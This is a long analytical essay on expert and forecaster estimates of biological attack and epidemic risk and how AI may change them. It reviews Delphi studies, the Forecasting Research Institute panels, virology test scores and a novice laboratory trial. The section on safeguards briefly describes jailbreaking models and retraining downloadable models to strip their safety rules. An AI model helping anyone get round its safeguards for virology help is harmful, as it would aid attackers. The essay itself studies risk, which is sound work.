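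Later writers mostly ignored Lugar's warning about the method. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that had cited the survey by mid-2023, and 105 of them used it uncritically or cited its results despite having doubts. Thirty-seven gave a median or an average, but only 14 mentioned how much the answers varied. Some critics argued that security experts tend to overstate threats. The philosopher Michael Huemer wrote that the people most inclined to worry about national security are the most likely to become experts in it. If that is right, former officials could give higher estimates than other people even if they had never seen classified information.

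Booker and colleagues advise against asking experts for the probability of such attacks over five or ten years. They would rather ask, for example, about the most likely path to a nuclear war or the weaknesses of current defences. Such questions would suit former officials, who can discuss causes more freely than specific cases. But the written answers would not provide the attempt rate, and anyone who needs a number would have to guess it from them.

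### The 2015 Delphi study

Ten years after Lugar's survey, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) focused on biological weapons. The US government was reviewing the security risks of legitimate research that might also help someone make a weapon, so the researchers wanted to know how likely an attack was.

In a Delphi study, 59 experts of varied backgrounds gave their views on the chance of a large biological attack within ten years, the most likely attacker and the most likely agent. Their opinions differed widely, according to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*. Because a Delphi study lets participants reconsider their answers, this disagreement is less likely to reflect carelessness than the disagreement in Lugar's survey, where people answered once.

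Boddie and colleagues also found that, on many questions, participants trained as biological scientists thought the use of biological weapons was less likely than other participants did. Participants over 50 thought an attack was more likely than those aged 21 to 49 did.

The difference by training could come from knowledge of laboratory work. Biologists know how often experiments fail, so they may doubt that terrorists would succeed. They may also have had a reason to play down the danger, because a higher estimate could lead to tighter rules for their own research. People with security backgrounds may know more about who wants such weapons and less about how hard they are to make. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* reports that intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited, ad hoc contact with science advisers.

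The age difference is even harder to interpret. On average, older participants had more years in which they could have held government jobs and read classified reports. They were also more likely to remember the Cold War, when the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, and to have been working when someone posted anthrax to US politicians and journalists in 2001. The age difference may also partly reflect training, if the older participants included fewer biologists. Dividing participants by both age and training would help to separate these explanations, but with 59 people, some of the groups would be very small.

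Eurasia Review reports that the researchers also asked whether the intelligence community could anticipate a biological attack. The answer affects how much former officials can add to a panel. Years without a warning are good evidence that attempts are rare if the agencies would probably notice a small group working quietly in a laboratory. If they would probably miss it, their files are weak evidence about the attempt rate, and so is a former official's experience of seeing no plots.

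If one group a year seriously tries to make a biological weapon and the agencies notice 80 percent of such groups, the chance that they would see nothing in five years is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they notice only 10 percent, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. An official who saw no plots in five years could almost rule out a rate of one a year in the first case, but not in the second. A survey that asks former officials for an attempt rate should also ask what share of attempts they think the agencies detect.

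Some of the disagreement about laboratory work is over facts that experiments could settle. Governments run such experiments, called biological threat characterisation, to find out what an attacker could do. In a later Delphi study, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, Watson, Watson and colleagues (2017) found support for continuing this research at the federal level, with review and oversight to limit the risks. They also called for discussion of a "red line" that such experiments should never cross.

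### Did people close to secret information answer differently?

The surveys don't show whether people who have seen classified files give different answers from those who haven't. Lugar left out serving administration officials and published no results by background. The Institute for Security and Technology included serving officials but did not separate their answers from the others. Boddie and colleagues compared people by training and age, which are at best rough signs of who had seen classified files. For example, a biologist in a government laboratory may have had a high clearance, and a 60-year-old professor of international relations may never have had one.

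The three sets of answers also can't be compared directly. In 2005, before modern AI existed, Lugar's experts gave probabilities of attacks with particular weapons. The practitioners in 2026 mostly ranked threats or chose from a list of statements about AI. If they seem more worried than Lugar's experts, the reason could be the technology, the questions or whom the organisers invited.

Even a clear difference between the estimates of former officials and outsiders could have several causes. Former officials might give higher estimates because they know about foiled plots, because worried people choose security careers, or because their old jobs trained them to plan for the worst. They might also give lower estimates because they have seen how incompetent most plotters are.

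A future survey could partly separate these causes by asking everyone two kinds of question. Access to intelligence files should help a lot in estimating how many serious attempts there were in the past ten years, but very little in estimating what share of biology graduates could make a virus. If former officials gave estimates three times as high as outsiders' on both, they would probably just be more pessimistic or less familiar with laboratories. If their estimates were three times as high for past attempts but the same for laboratory skill, secret information would be a more likely explanation, although rumours among colleagues could produce the same pattern. The organisers would also need to recruit enough former officials to report results for them as a group.

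## What did the forecasting studies of 2025 and 2026 ask and find?

The 2026 survey of practitioners mostly produced rankings, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels for probabilities. In its 2025 study, the median specialist gave a 0.3 percent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult test. In mid-2026, the median expert on a larger panel gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. None of these numbers is an estimate of misuse alone, and the institute does not list former intelligence officials as a group in its description of either panel.

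### Who took part in 2025

The institute ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Of the 46 specialists, 11 had expertise in biosecurity only, 8 in laboratory biology only, and the rest had both. Nearly half had studied a branch of biology and about a quarter had studied medicine. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, was one of the study's thirteen authors.

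An online essay, *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, notes that the institute invited about 1,500 specialists and that 46 of them, or 3 percent, finished. The institute had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. The essay argues that readers should not change their minds much based on such a small share, since the people who agreed to take part may be unusually interested in what could be a fringe concern.

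This is a fair objection to treating the median as the opinion of the whole field. Virologists who think AI-assisted bioweapons are unrealistic have little reason to spend ten hours on them. But some sceptics may have joined to argue the point, and nobody can tell how large the bias is without knowing what the other 1,450 or so people think.

The essay's author prefers a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity experts took part. That response rate is much better, but 13 is a very small group. As the essay describes it, the survey also measured how concerned the experts were, so its results can't replace the 0.3 percent in a calculation.

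### The test scenarios

Participants first estimated the baseline risk for 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a certain level by the first quarter of 2026.

The best-known scenario supposed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. According to TIME, safety experts have long thought that the difficulty of this kind of troubleshooting holds terrorist groups back. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, co-wrote the study.

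In this scenario, the specialists' median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3 percent (about one such epidemic every 330 years) to 1.5 percent (about one every 67 years). Each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the expected number of deaths rises from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. Some of the other scenarios produced similar increases.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives numbers for the specialists and describes the superforecasters' results as similar. In its chart of the specialists' answers, the lines on either side of the median show 95 percent confidence intervals. These intervals show how precisely the median can be estimated from 46 answers, and they can be quite short even if the answers are far apart.

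A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a better idea of the spread of forecasts. After August 2025, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about nearly the same event in 2028, in connection with Active Site's laboratory trial. The only stated difference was that an outbreak would also count if it did at least $1 trillion of damage. The institute reports that the median was again 0.3 percent, with a quarter of respondents putting the risk at 0.005 percent (1 in 20,000) or less and a quarter putting it at 1 percent or more.

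### Accidents probably count

In the later survey, the institute defined a "human-caused" epidemic to include accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks. The 2025 study used the same phrase for almost the same event, so its 0.3 percent estimate very probably includes accidents too. It would also include an attack by a state, which Righetti leaves out of the lone-wolf model.

Accidents could make up a large part of the baseline. No terrorist has caused an epidemic on this scale, but Righetti lists the 1977 "Russian flu" as a possible accidental release, and some people think COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A forecaster who counts one or both of these would start from one or two human-caused epidemics in about 50 years, or 2 to 4 percent a year, while one who counts neither would start much lower. Two forecasters could therefore disagree greatly about the baseline even if they agreed completely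 about terrorists and AI.

The share of accidents also affects how much misuse must rise to produce a fivefold increase in total risk. If half of the 0.3 percent baseline comes from accidents, and AI does not change the risk of accidents, the risk of deliberate attacks rises from 0.15 to 1.35 percent, a ninefold increase. If accidents make up four fifths of the baseline, the risk of attacks rises 21-fold. AI could also cause more accidents, for example by encouraging amateurs to work with viruses at home, in which case the increase in attacks would be smaller.

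An estimator who needs a figure for misuse therefore can't use the 0.3 percent as it stands. A future survey could easily fix this by asking for separate probabilities of deliberate and accidental releases.

### How the baseline and the conditional forecast fit together

The 1.5 percent also contains some information about what the specialists expected from AI. A person's overall estimate of a risk should be an average of two conditional estimates, one for the case where AI passes the test and one for the case where it doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is:

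overall risk = (chance of passing × risk if AI passes) + (chance of not passing × risk if it doesn't)

Someone who puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI passes the test can't consistently give AI more than a 20 percent chance of passing, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent is already 0.3 percent. If they give AI a 10 percent chance, the cases where it passes contribute 0.15 percentage points to the overall risk. The other 0.15 points must come from the 90 percent of cases where AI fails, so the risk in those cases is about 0.17 percent. An epidemic is then nine times as likely if AI passes as if it fails. The published increase is only fivefold because it compares the 1.5 percent with the overall 0.3 percent.

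The rule applies to each person's answers, and group medians can break it slightly, but it fits what the participants said about timing. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach these levels between 2030 and 2040, so they must have thought early 2026 was unlikely.

The 0.3 percent baseline also goes out of date as a measure of current risk once AI passes the test. SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the study was published. By the median specialist's reasoning, the estimate for 2028 should then have been about 1.5 percent.

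The later survey's respondents answered after o3 had passed, yet their median was still 0.3 percent. Their apparent reaction to the real result was much weaker than the reaction people had predicted to a hypothetical one. Many of the later respondents were probably not in the earlier survey, and some may not have known about the test result. Others may have thought that AI companies had improved their safeguards in the meantime, or that a written test matters less than they would once have guessed. In July 2025, the institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original specialists again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted. That would be a much better check, because it would compare each person's forecast with their own later opinion.

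### What the test result causes and what it signals

The specialists estimated the risk in a world where AI had passed the test by early 2026 and had probably advanced in other ways too. They did not attribute the whole increase to AI's skill at virology. TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", which treats the whole increase as an effect of that skill.

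Suppose a forecaster thinks that good troubleshooting advice alone would raise the risk from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. The forecaster also reasons that if AI can match top virologists in early 2026, it will probably be able to plan an attack from start to finish by 2028, and adds 0.9 percentage points for that. The conditional forecast is then 1.5 percent. Most of the increase comes from what the forecaster infers about later models from the test result, so a company that made its model refuse every virology question would remove at most 0.3 points.

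For the same reason, adding up the increases from several scenarios would be a mistake. Suppose a forecaster hears that AI has matched the virologists and has also answered long written questions about biological threats very well. Both results are evidence that AI is advancing quickly, so the second adds less to the estimate than it would alone.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That is a much more alarming practical ability than doing well on a test, yet the median specialist's estimate under this scenario was 1.25 percent, slightly less than the 1.5 percent for the test. One explanation is that participants took the test result as a sign of broad expertise, but thought the influenza scenario involved only one laboratory skill. Another is that they doubted many more people would try to make a virus if more were able to. The gap may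 also mean nothing, because it is small and people often choose round numbers such as 1 or 2 percent when they estimate rare events.

The influenza scenario is close to what a laboratory trial can measure, so in its later survey the institute asked respondents to imagine that Active Site repeated its trial of novices in 2026 with newer models.

| Imagined success rate for novices with AI | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
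|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the middle row, novices without AI succeeded only 5 percent of the time, so AI made success five times as likely, but respondents' estimate of the risk of an outbreak only about doubled. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that respondents saw the trial as a relevant signal of risk. Respondents evidently also thought that much of the danger came from accidents and skilled biologists, or depended on other factors, such as whether anyone tries an attack.

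The sevenfold increase in Righetti's AI scenario is larger than the survey's, but the two results don't contradict each other. Righetti changed several parts of a narrower risk, while the survey changed one part of a risk that also includes accidents and state actors, which make the proportional increase smaller.

### Safeguards in the forecasts

The 2025 participants also estimated how much two kinds of safeguards would help if AI had enabled either 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make influenza.

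One was control of the models. Governments would require the most advanced models to be proprietary, meaning that companies keep the model's files instead of letting anyone download them. People who have these files can retrain a model to ignore its safety rules. Companies would also protect their models against jailbreaking, the use of carefully worded requests to get answers that a model should refuse.

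The other was control of DNA, in which the major economies would legally require companies that make genetic material to check their customers and orders.

In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the two safeguards together reduced the median specialist's estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. This removed almost nine tenths of the increase from AI over the 0.3 percent baseline. The safeguards also brought the estimate close to the baseline in the scenario where 10 percent of non-experts could make influenza.

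These numbers apply if safeguards are nearly universal. But a law in one country would not bind a DNA company in another, and an attacker might need only one capable model that anyone could download. When Panjabi wrote in October 2026, the American bill on screening DNA orders had not advanced since January. An estimator should therefore not assume that the risk has already fallen to 0.4 percent.

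If all the major economies agreed to screen DNA orders, their governments would probably also be paying more attention to disease surveillance, laboratory security and terrorism. Some forecasters may have counted the benefits of that attention without saying so. The 0.85 points could then overstate what the two measures would achieve on their own.

### What the missing officials mean for the 0.3 percent

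The institute found its specialists through universities, workshops and think tanks. Some of them may once have worked in government and read classified reports, but the institute did not invite former intelligence officials as a group, so the study doesn't show what such officials think.

If a few former officials happened to take part, their estimates would have little effect on the median. If four had joined the 46 specialists and all given very high estimates, the median would have been the same whether they said 2 percent or 20 percent.

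The specialists are well suited to judging whether a novice could grow a virus with a chatbot's help. They are less suited to estimating the attempt rate, which requires much more classified information. The same survey produced the high estimates of that rate, around 10 per million for trained biologists, that Righetti suspected were partly due to a misreading. A panel with former counterterrorism officials might have given a very different rate, or given the same rate with better reasons.

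The absence of former officials from the 2025 panel has one advantage. An intelligence agency that knows of several foiled plots can adjust the panel's public estimate with less risk of counting those plots twice. Former officials might already have allowed for them.

### The panel of June 2026

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts were chosen for their knowledge of AI, so their expertise differs from that of the virologists and biosecurity researchers in the 2025 study.

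*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the ninth round of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked for the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among members of the public.

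If the event happens at all, both the experts and the superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians for whether and when it happens gives an overall chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035.

Much of the 62 percent concerns causes other than misuse. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems ranked next. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, level with transport accidents. A deadly blackout caused by a faulty AI controller and a hospital cyberattack that killed 50 patients would both count as the event. The 62 percent can't be divided among the causes without asking the forecasters for a probability for each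 one.

### Slow and rapid progress

For several questions, the institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The most serious harm was a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That would now be more than 800 million people. The median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe related to AI:

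| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 times |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 times |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 times |

The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which is correct for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. To get a single estimate from a row, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. If rapid progress has a 20 percent chance and slow progress 60 percent, the other 20 percent is for something in between, for which the table has no figure. Giving slow progress the full 80 percent makes the risk by 2100 about 3.6 percent.

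In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, putting it at 15 percent with rapid progress. The median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30 percent of the total risk with slow progress. Some forecasters said AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. They might count a pandemic or a nuclear war as AI-related even if AI played a small part, so two people who expect the same future could attribute different shares of the risk to AI.

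Cybercrime is the harm in this survey that most clearly involves deliberate misuse, and new figures on it appear every year. Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to it in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022.

| Year | Median forecast, slow progress | Median forecast, rapid progress | If losses kept growing as in 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
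| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The last column extrapolates the growth of the previous three years, about 27 percent a year. By 2031 it is above the experts' median even for rapid progress. The experts therefore expected the growth of cybercrime to slow, although many wrote that AI would make deception easier and that attackers had the advantage. With rapid progress, they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more, so the trend is within the range they considered possible.

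The experts forecast fraud losses $6 billion higher for 2026 if AI progress was going to be rapid by 2030. Progress made in 2029 can't affect fraud in 2026, and much of 2026 had already passed when they answered, so they were treating rapid progress as a signal of higher losses rather than a cause. They may have reasoned that rapid progress by 2030 would mean AI was already improving faster in 2026, or was already more useful to criminals than they had thought.

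Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert also gave about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not count, because the question was about restricting a release and Anthropic had already released both models. Most people would probably call the order a government restriction on AI, so citing the forecast without the question's exact wording could mislead them.

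### Where the two studies can be compared

The forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are for very different events.

| | Epidemic (2025) | Major harm event (2026) | Global catastrophe (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest event that counts | More than 100,000 deaths | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Deaths of over 10% of people alive |
| Period | The year 2028 | Until the end of 2050 | Until 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
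| Cause | People, on purpose or probably by accident | AI, with or without a human attacker | AI |
| Assumption about AI | None, or a test result in early 2026 | None | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 |
| Median specialist or expert | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passes the virology test | 62% | By 2100, 2% or 10% |

The 2025 question and the 2026 question about a major harm event only partly overlap, so the difference between 0.3 and 62 percent does not mean that experts became more worried. An epidemic that a terrorist started with essential help from AI would count under both. An ordinary laboratory leak would count only under the 2025 question, and a cyberattack only under the 2026 one.

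The two forecasts are numerically compatible. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic were 1.5 percent from 2028 to 2050, the chance of at least one would be 29 percent. At 0.3 percent a year, it would be about 7 percent. Both are well below the larger forecast of 62 percent, so that forecast could include AI-assisted epidemics alongside blackouts, cyberattacks and military accidents. This is a weak test, since almost any epidemic forecast would have passed it.

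Both studies also produced a fivefold increase, but from different comparisons. The 2025 figure compares a world where AI passes a test with the specialists' overall expectation, and the 2026 figure compares rapid progress with slow progress, so the match doesn't show that the two panels agree about how dangerous AI progress is. As the earlier calculation showed, the 2025 increase would be about ninefold if a forecaster gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing and compared passing with not passing. The two studies also share a method, and four of the 2025 study's thirteen authors, including Tetlock, helped write the paper that introduced the 2026 panel.

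## How accurate were the panels where their forecasts could be checked?

Forecasts of an epidemic in 2028 can't be scored yet, but similar panels have forecast AI test scores, the result of a laboratory trial and biological attacks over a decade, and those outcomes are now known. The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The attack forecasts provide much less evidence of accuracy, because there was apparently only one attack in that decade.

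### The virology test

The median respondent in the 2025 study expected AI to match the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

The test covers practical laboratory problems but leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model earns credit only for selecting all the correct statements and no others. A question with six statements has 64 possible answers, so a random guess is right less than 2 percent of the time. This strictness helps explain why human experts score only about 21 percent on the questions that don't need images.

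The institute ran a separate study with SecureBio, which created the test, to compare o3 with the human teams. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, o3 also did better than 94 percent of individual virologists on questions from their own specialties.

Later models have done better. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52 percent on the full test and beat every expert who had taken it. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously beaten them all. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave results for 13 models that anyone can download. On the 107 questions without images, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 percent, Reflection AI's own Beam 52 percent and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, 50.5 percent. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, which includes the image questions,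 and newer proprietary models may score higher.

The results for downloadable models also affect the 2025 panel's forecasts about safeguards, because the panel assumed that the most advanced models would be proprietary. Downloadable models now score more than twice as high as human experts on the test that worried the panel most.

Reaching one level of AI capability early doesn't prove that the panel's dates were badly wrong overall. The study described thirteen levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported in mid-2025 that AI had reached this one and probably one other. Even if the panel's dates were right on average, we would expect AI to reach a few of the thirteen levels early. An older tournament with more questions provides stronger evidence that forecasters underestimate AI.

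### AI questions from the 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on well-known tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

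| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

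Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the Olympiad question, the specialists gave the outcome a probability of 8.6 percent, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3 percent. The difference looks small in Brier scores, which are about 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters, with 1 being the worst possible score.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and again the superforecasters were closer. In all these cases, the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists, which made them more accurate about climate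 technology but less accurate about AI.

Across all scored questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

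The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on the short-term questions had different views about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so trusting the most accurate forecasters would not settle the argument about long-term risk.

### A trial with 153 novices

An estimate of misuse depends on what a person can do with a model's help, while test scores measure only how well the model itself answers questions. Active Site, a research nonprofit, measured what people could do with such help in a laboratory trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

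The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models included o3, and their safety filters were off.

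The study mainly measured how many people in each group completed three core tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. Broadly, participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. The scientists who checked the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Before the results were known, the 77 superforecasters, biosecurity specialists and virologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey predicted them.

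| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity specialists | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

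The 12 percent forecast for the internet-only group was not far off. If each of the 76 participants had that chance of success, five or fewer would succeed about 9 percent of the time. The forecast for the AI group was much worse. If each of the 77 participants had the forecast 27 percent chance, four or fewer would succeed about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16 percent, a result that low would happen only about once in 280 trials.

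The researchers' own planning assumptions were further from the results than the panel's median forecast. They had chosen the size of the trial based on those assumptions, so with so few successes in either group, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's results are consistent with a modest benefit from AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, at 16 percent against 18. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95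 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35.

The panel's medians of 12 and 27 percent imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just inside that range. The virologists' medians, 30 and 40 percent, imply a factor of 1.33, almost exactly the model's central estimate. They had greatly overestimated what beginners could do, but perhaps not how much AI would add. (A ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio that a typical virologist had in mind, so this is only suggestive.)

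The result is also relevant to Righetti's AI scenario, in which a laboratory trial finds an improvement of 10 percentage points among science and engineering graduates. Active Site's trial was shorter than the one in the scenario, most of its participants hadn't graduated, and the virus was easier to make. But a standard calculation from its results gives a range for the effect of AI from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not provide a 10-point improvement under the trial's conditions.

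### Weak evidence that superforecasters did better

The superforecasters had the most accurate medians and the virologists the least accurate, but the differences could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the superforecasters with all the specialists together. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one it found would occur 24 percent of the time for the AI forecasts and 73 percent of the time for the internet-only ones. When it compared the virologists with everyone else, the figures were 6.5 and 18 percent. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5 percent.

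The institute also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new random samples from the respondents and recalculates the medians. The superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by the biosecurity specialists and then the virologists, in more than 75 percent of the samples. The institute calls this ordering robust, which seems generous because up to a quarter of the samples could have given a different order.

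The main problem is that all the forecasters were predicting the same trial, and a larger sample of forecasters would not solve it. If the tasks had been slightly easier and 30 percent of the internet-only group had finished, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters. The institute scored people on 12 questions with known outcomes, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity specialists. None were virologists, although 17 of the 77 forecasters were, so about three would be expected in the top 15 if accuracy were unrelated to background. But the questions are related, so someone who was too optimistic about the novices would probably have done badly on many of them.

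*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) cites a 2023 survey in which Rhys asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of economic development programmes. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the answer. Hong and colleagues cite work by Della Vigna and Vivalt which found that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. Active Site's forecasters may have made the same mistake, which is not specific to biology or AI.

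The superforecasters' record in the 2022 tournament suggests another explanation, which is that they tend to expect little change and so look skilled when little changes. They predicted less progress in AI and climate technology than the specialists did, and less success for the novices. An estimator who relied on superforecasters because of the laboratory trial would have been badly misled about AI's test scores.

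### From the trial result to the risk of an epidemic

Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The result surprised most of the forecasters, but they lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak only slightly. They made a much larger cut to their estimates of how many novices could complete a longer procedure for making a virus. Evidence about novices affects only part of the outbreak risk, which also includes accidents and attacks by trained biologists.

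The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately initially gave a median risk of 0.18 percent for 2028, compared with 0.3 percent for all 77 people. After seeing the results, the 15 lowered their median to 0.1 percent. Their lower estimates are consistent with a better understanding of laboratory work leading to less concern, but the gap is small compared with the disagreement within each group. The middle half of the initial answers ran from 0.01 to 0.725 percent among the 15 and from 0.005 to 1 percent among all 77, so a person's accuracy on the trial was a very poor guide to their risk estimate.

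The forecasters agreed more closely in the second survey, but they had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial results. Some may have moved toward the group simply because they saw they were outliers. Their agreement therefore doesn't show how much of the dispute the trial settled.

The forecasters also predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7 percent in 2026, rising to 11 percent in 2030. For 2026, half the forecasters chose a number between 6 and 7.5 percent. In a group of 77, one more success would raise the result by 1.3 percentage points, which is almost the width of that range. The forecasters had overestimated the models of 2025, but they may now be underestimating later ones. Their forecasts for 2030 allow for only a modest improvement, and similar panels have repeatedly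 underestimated AI progress.

### Later studies of uplift

Studies with other tasks and newer models have given mixed results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes an experiment where novices answered biology questions and completed tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Its main evidence on laboratory work is still Active Site's trial. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through the recovery of a live virus, although a novice might still struggle to follow good guidance.

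In November 2026, Reflection AI published a study in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus, with only an AI model to help them. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. A specialist scored the plans against a list of necessary elements, and nobody tried them in a laboratory. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero.

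Both models had scored at least 50 percent on the text questions of the virology test, more than double the experts' 21 percent. Yet the median novice using either model could not write a plan that earned any points. A model's test score can therefore be a poor predictor of what a beginner will achieve with it in an afternoon.

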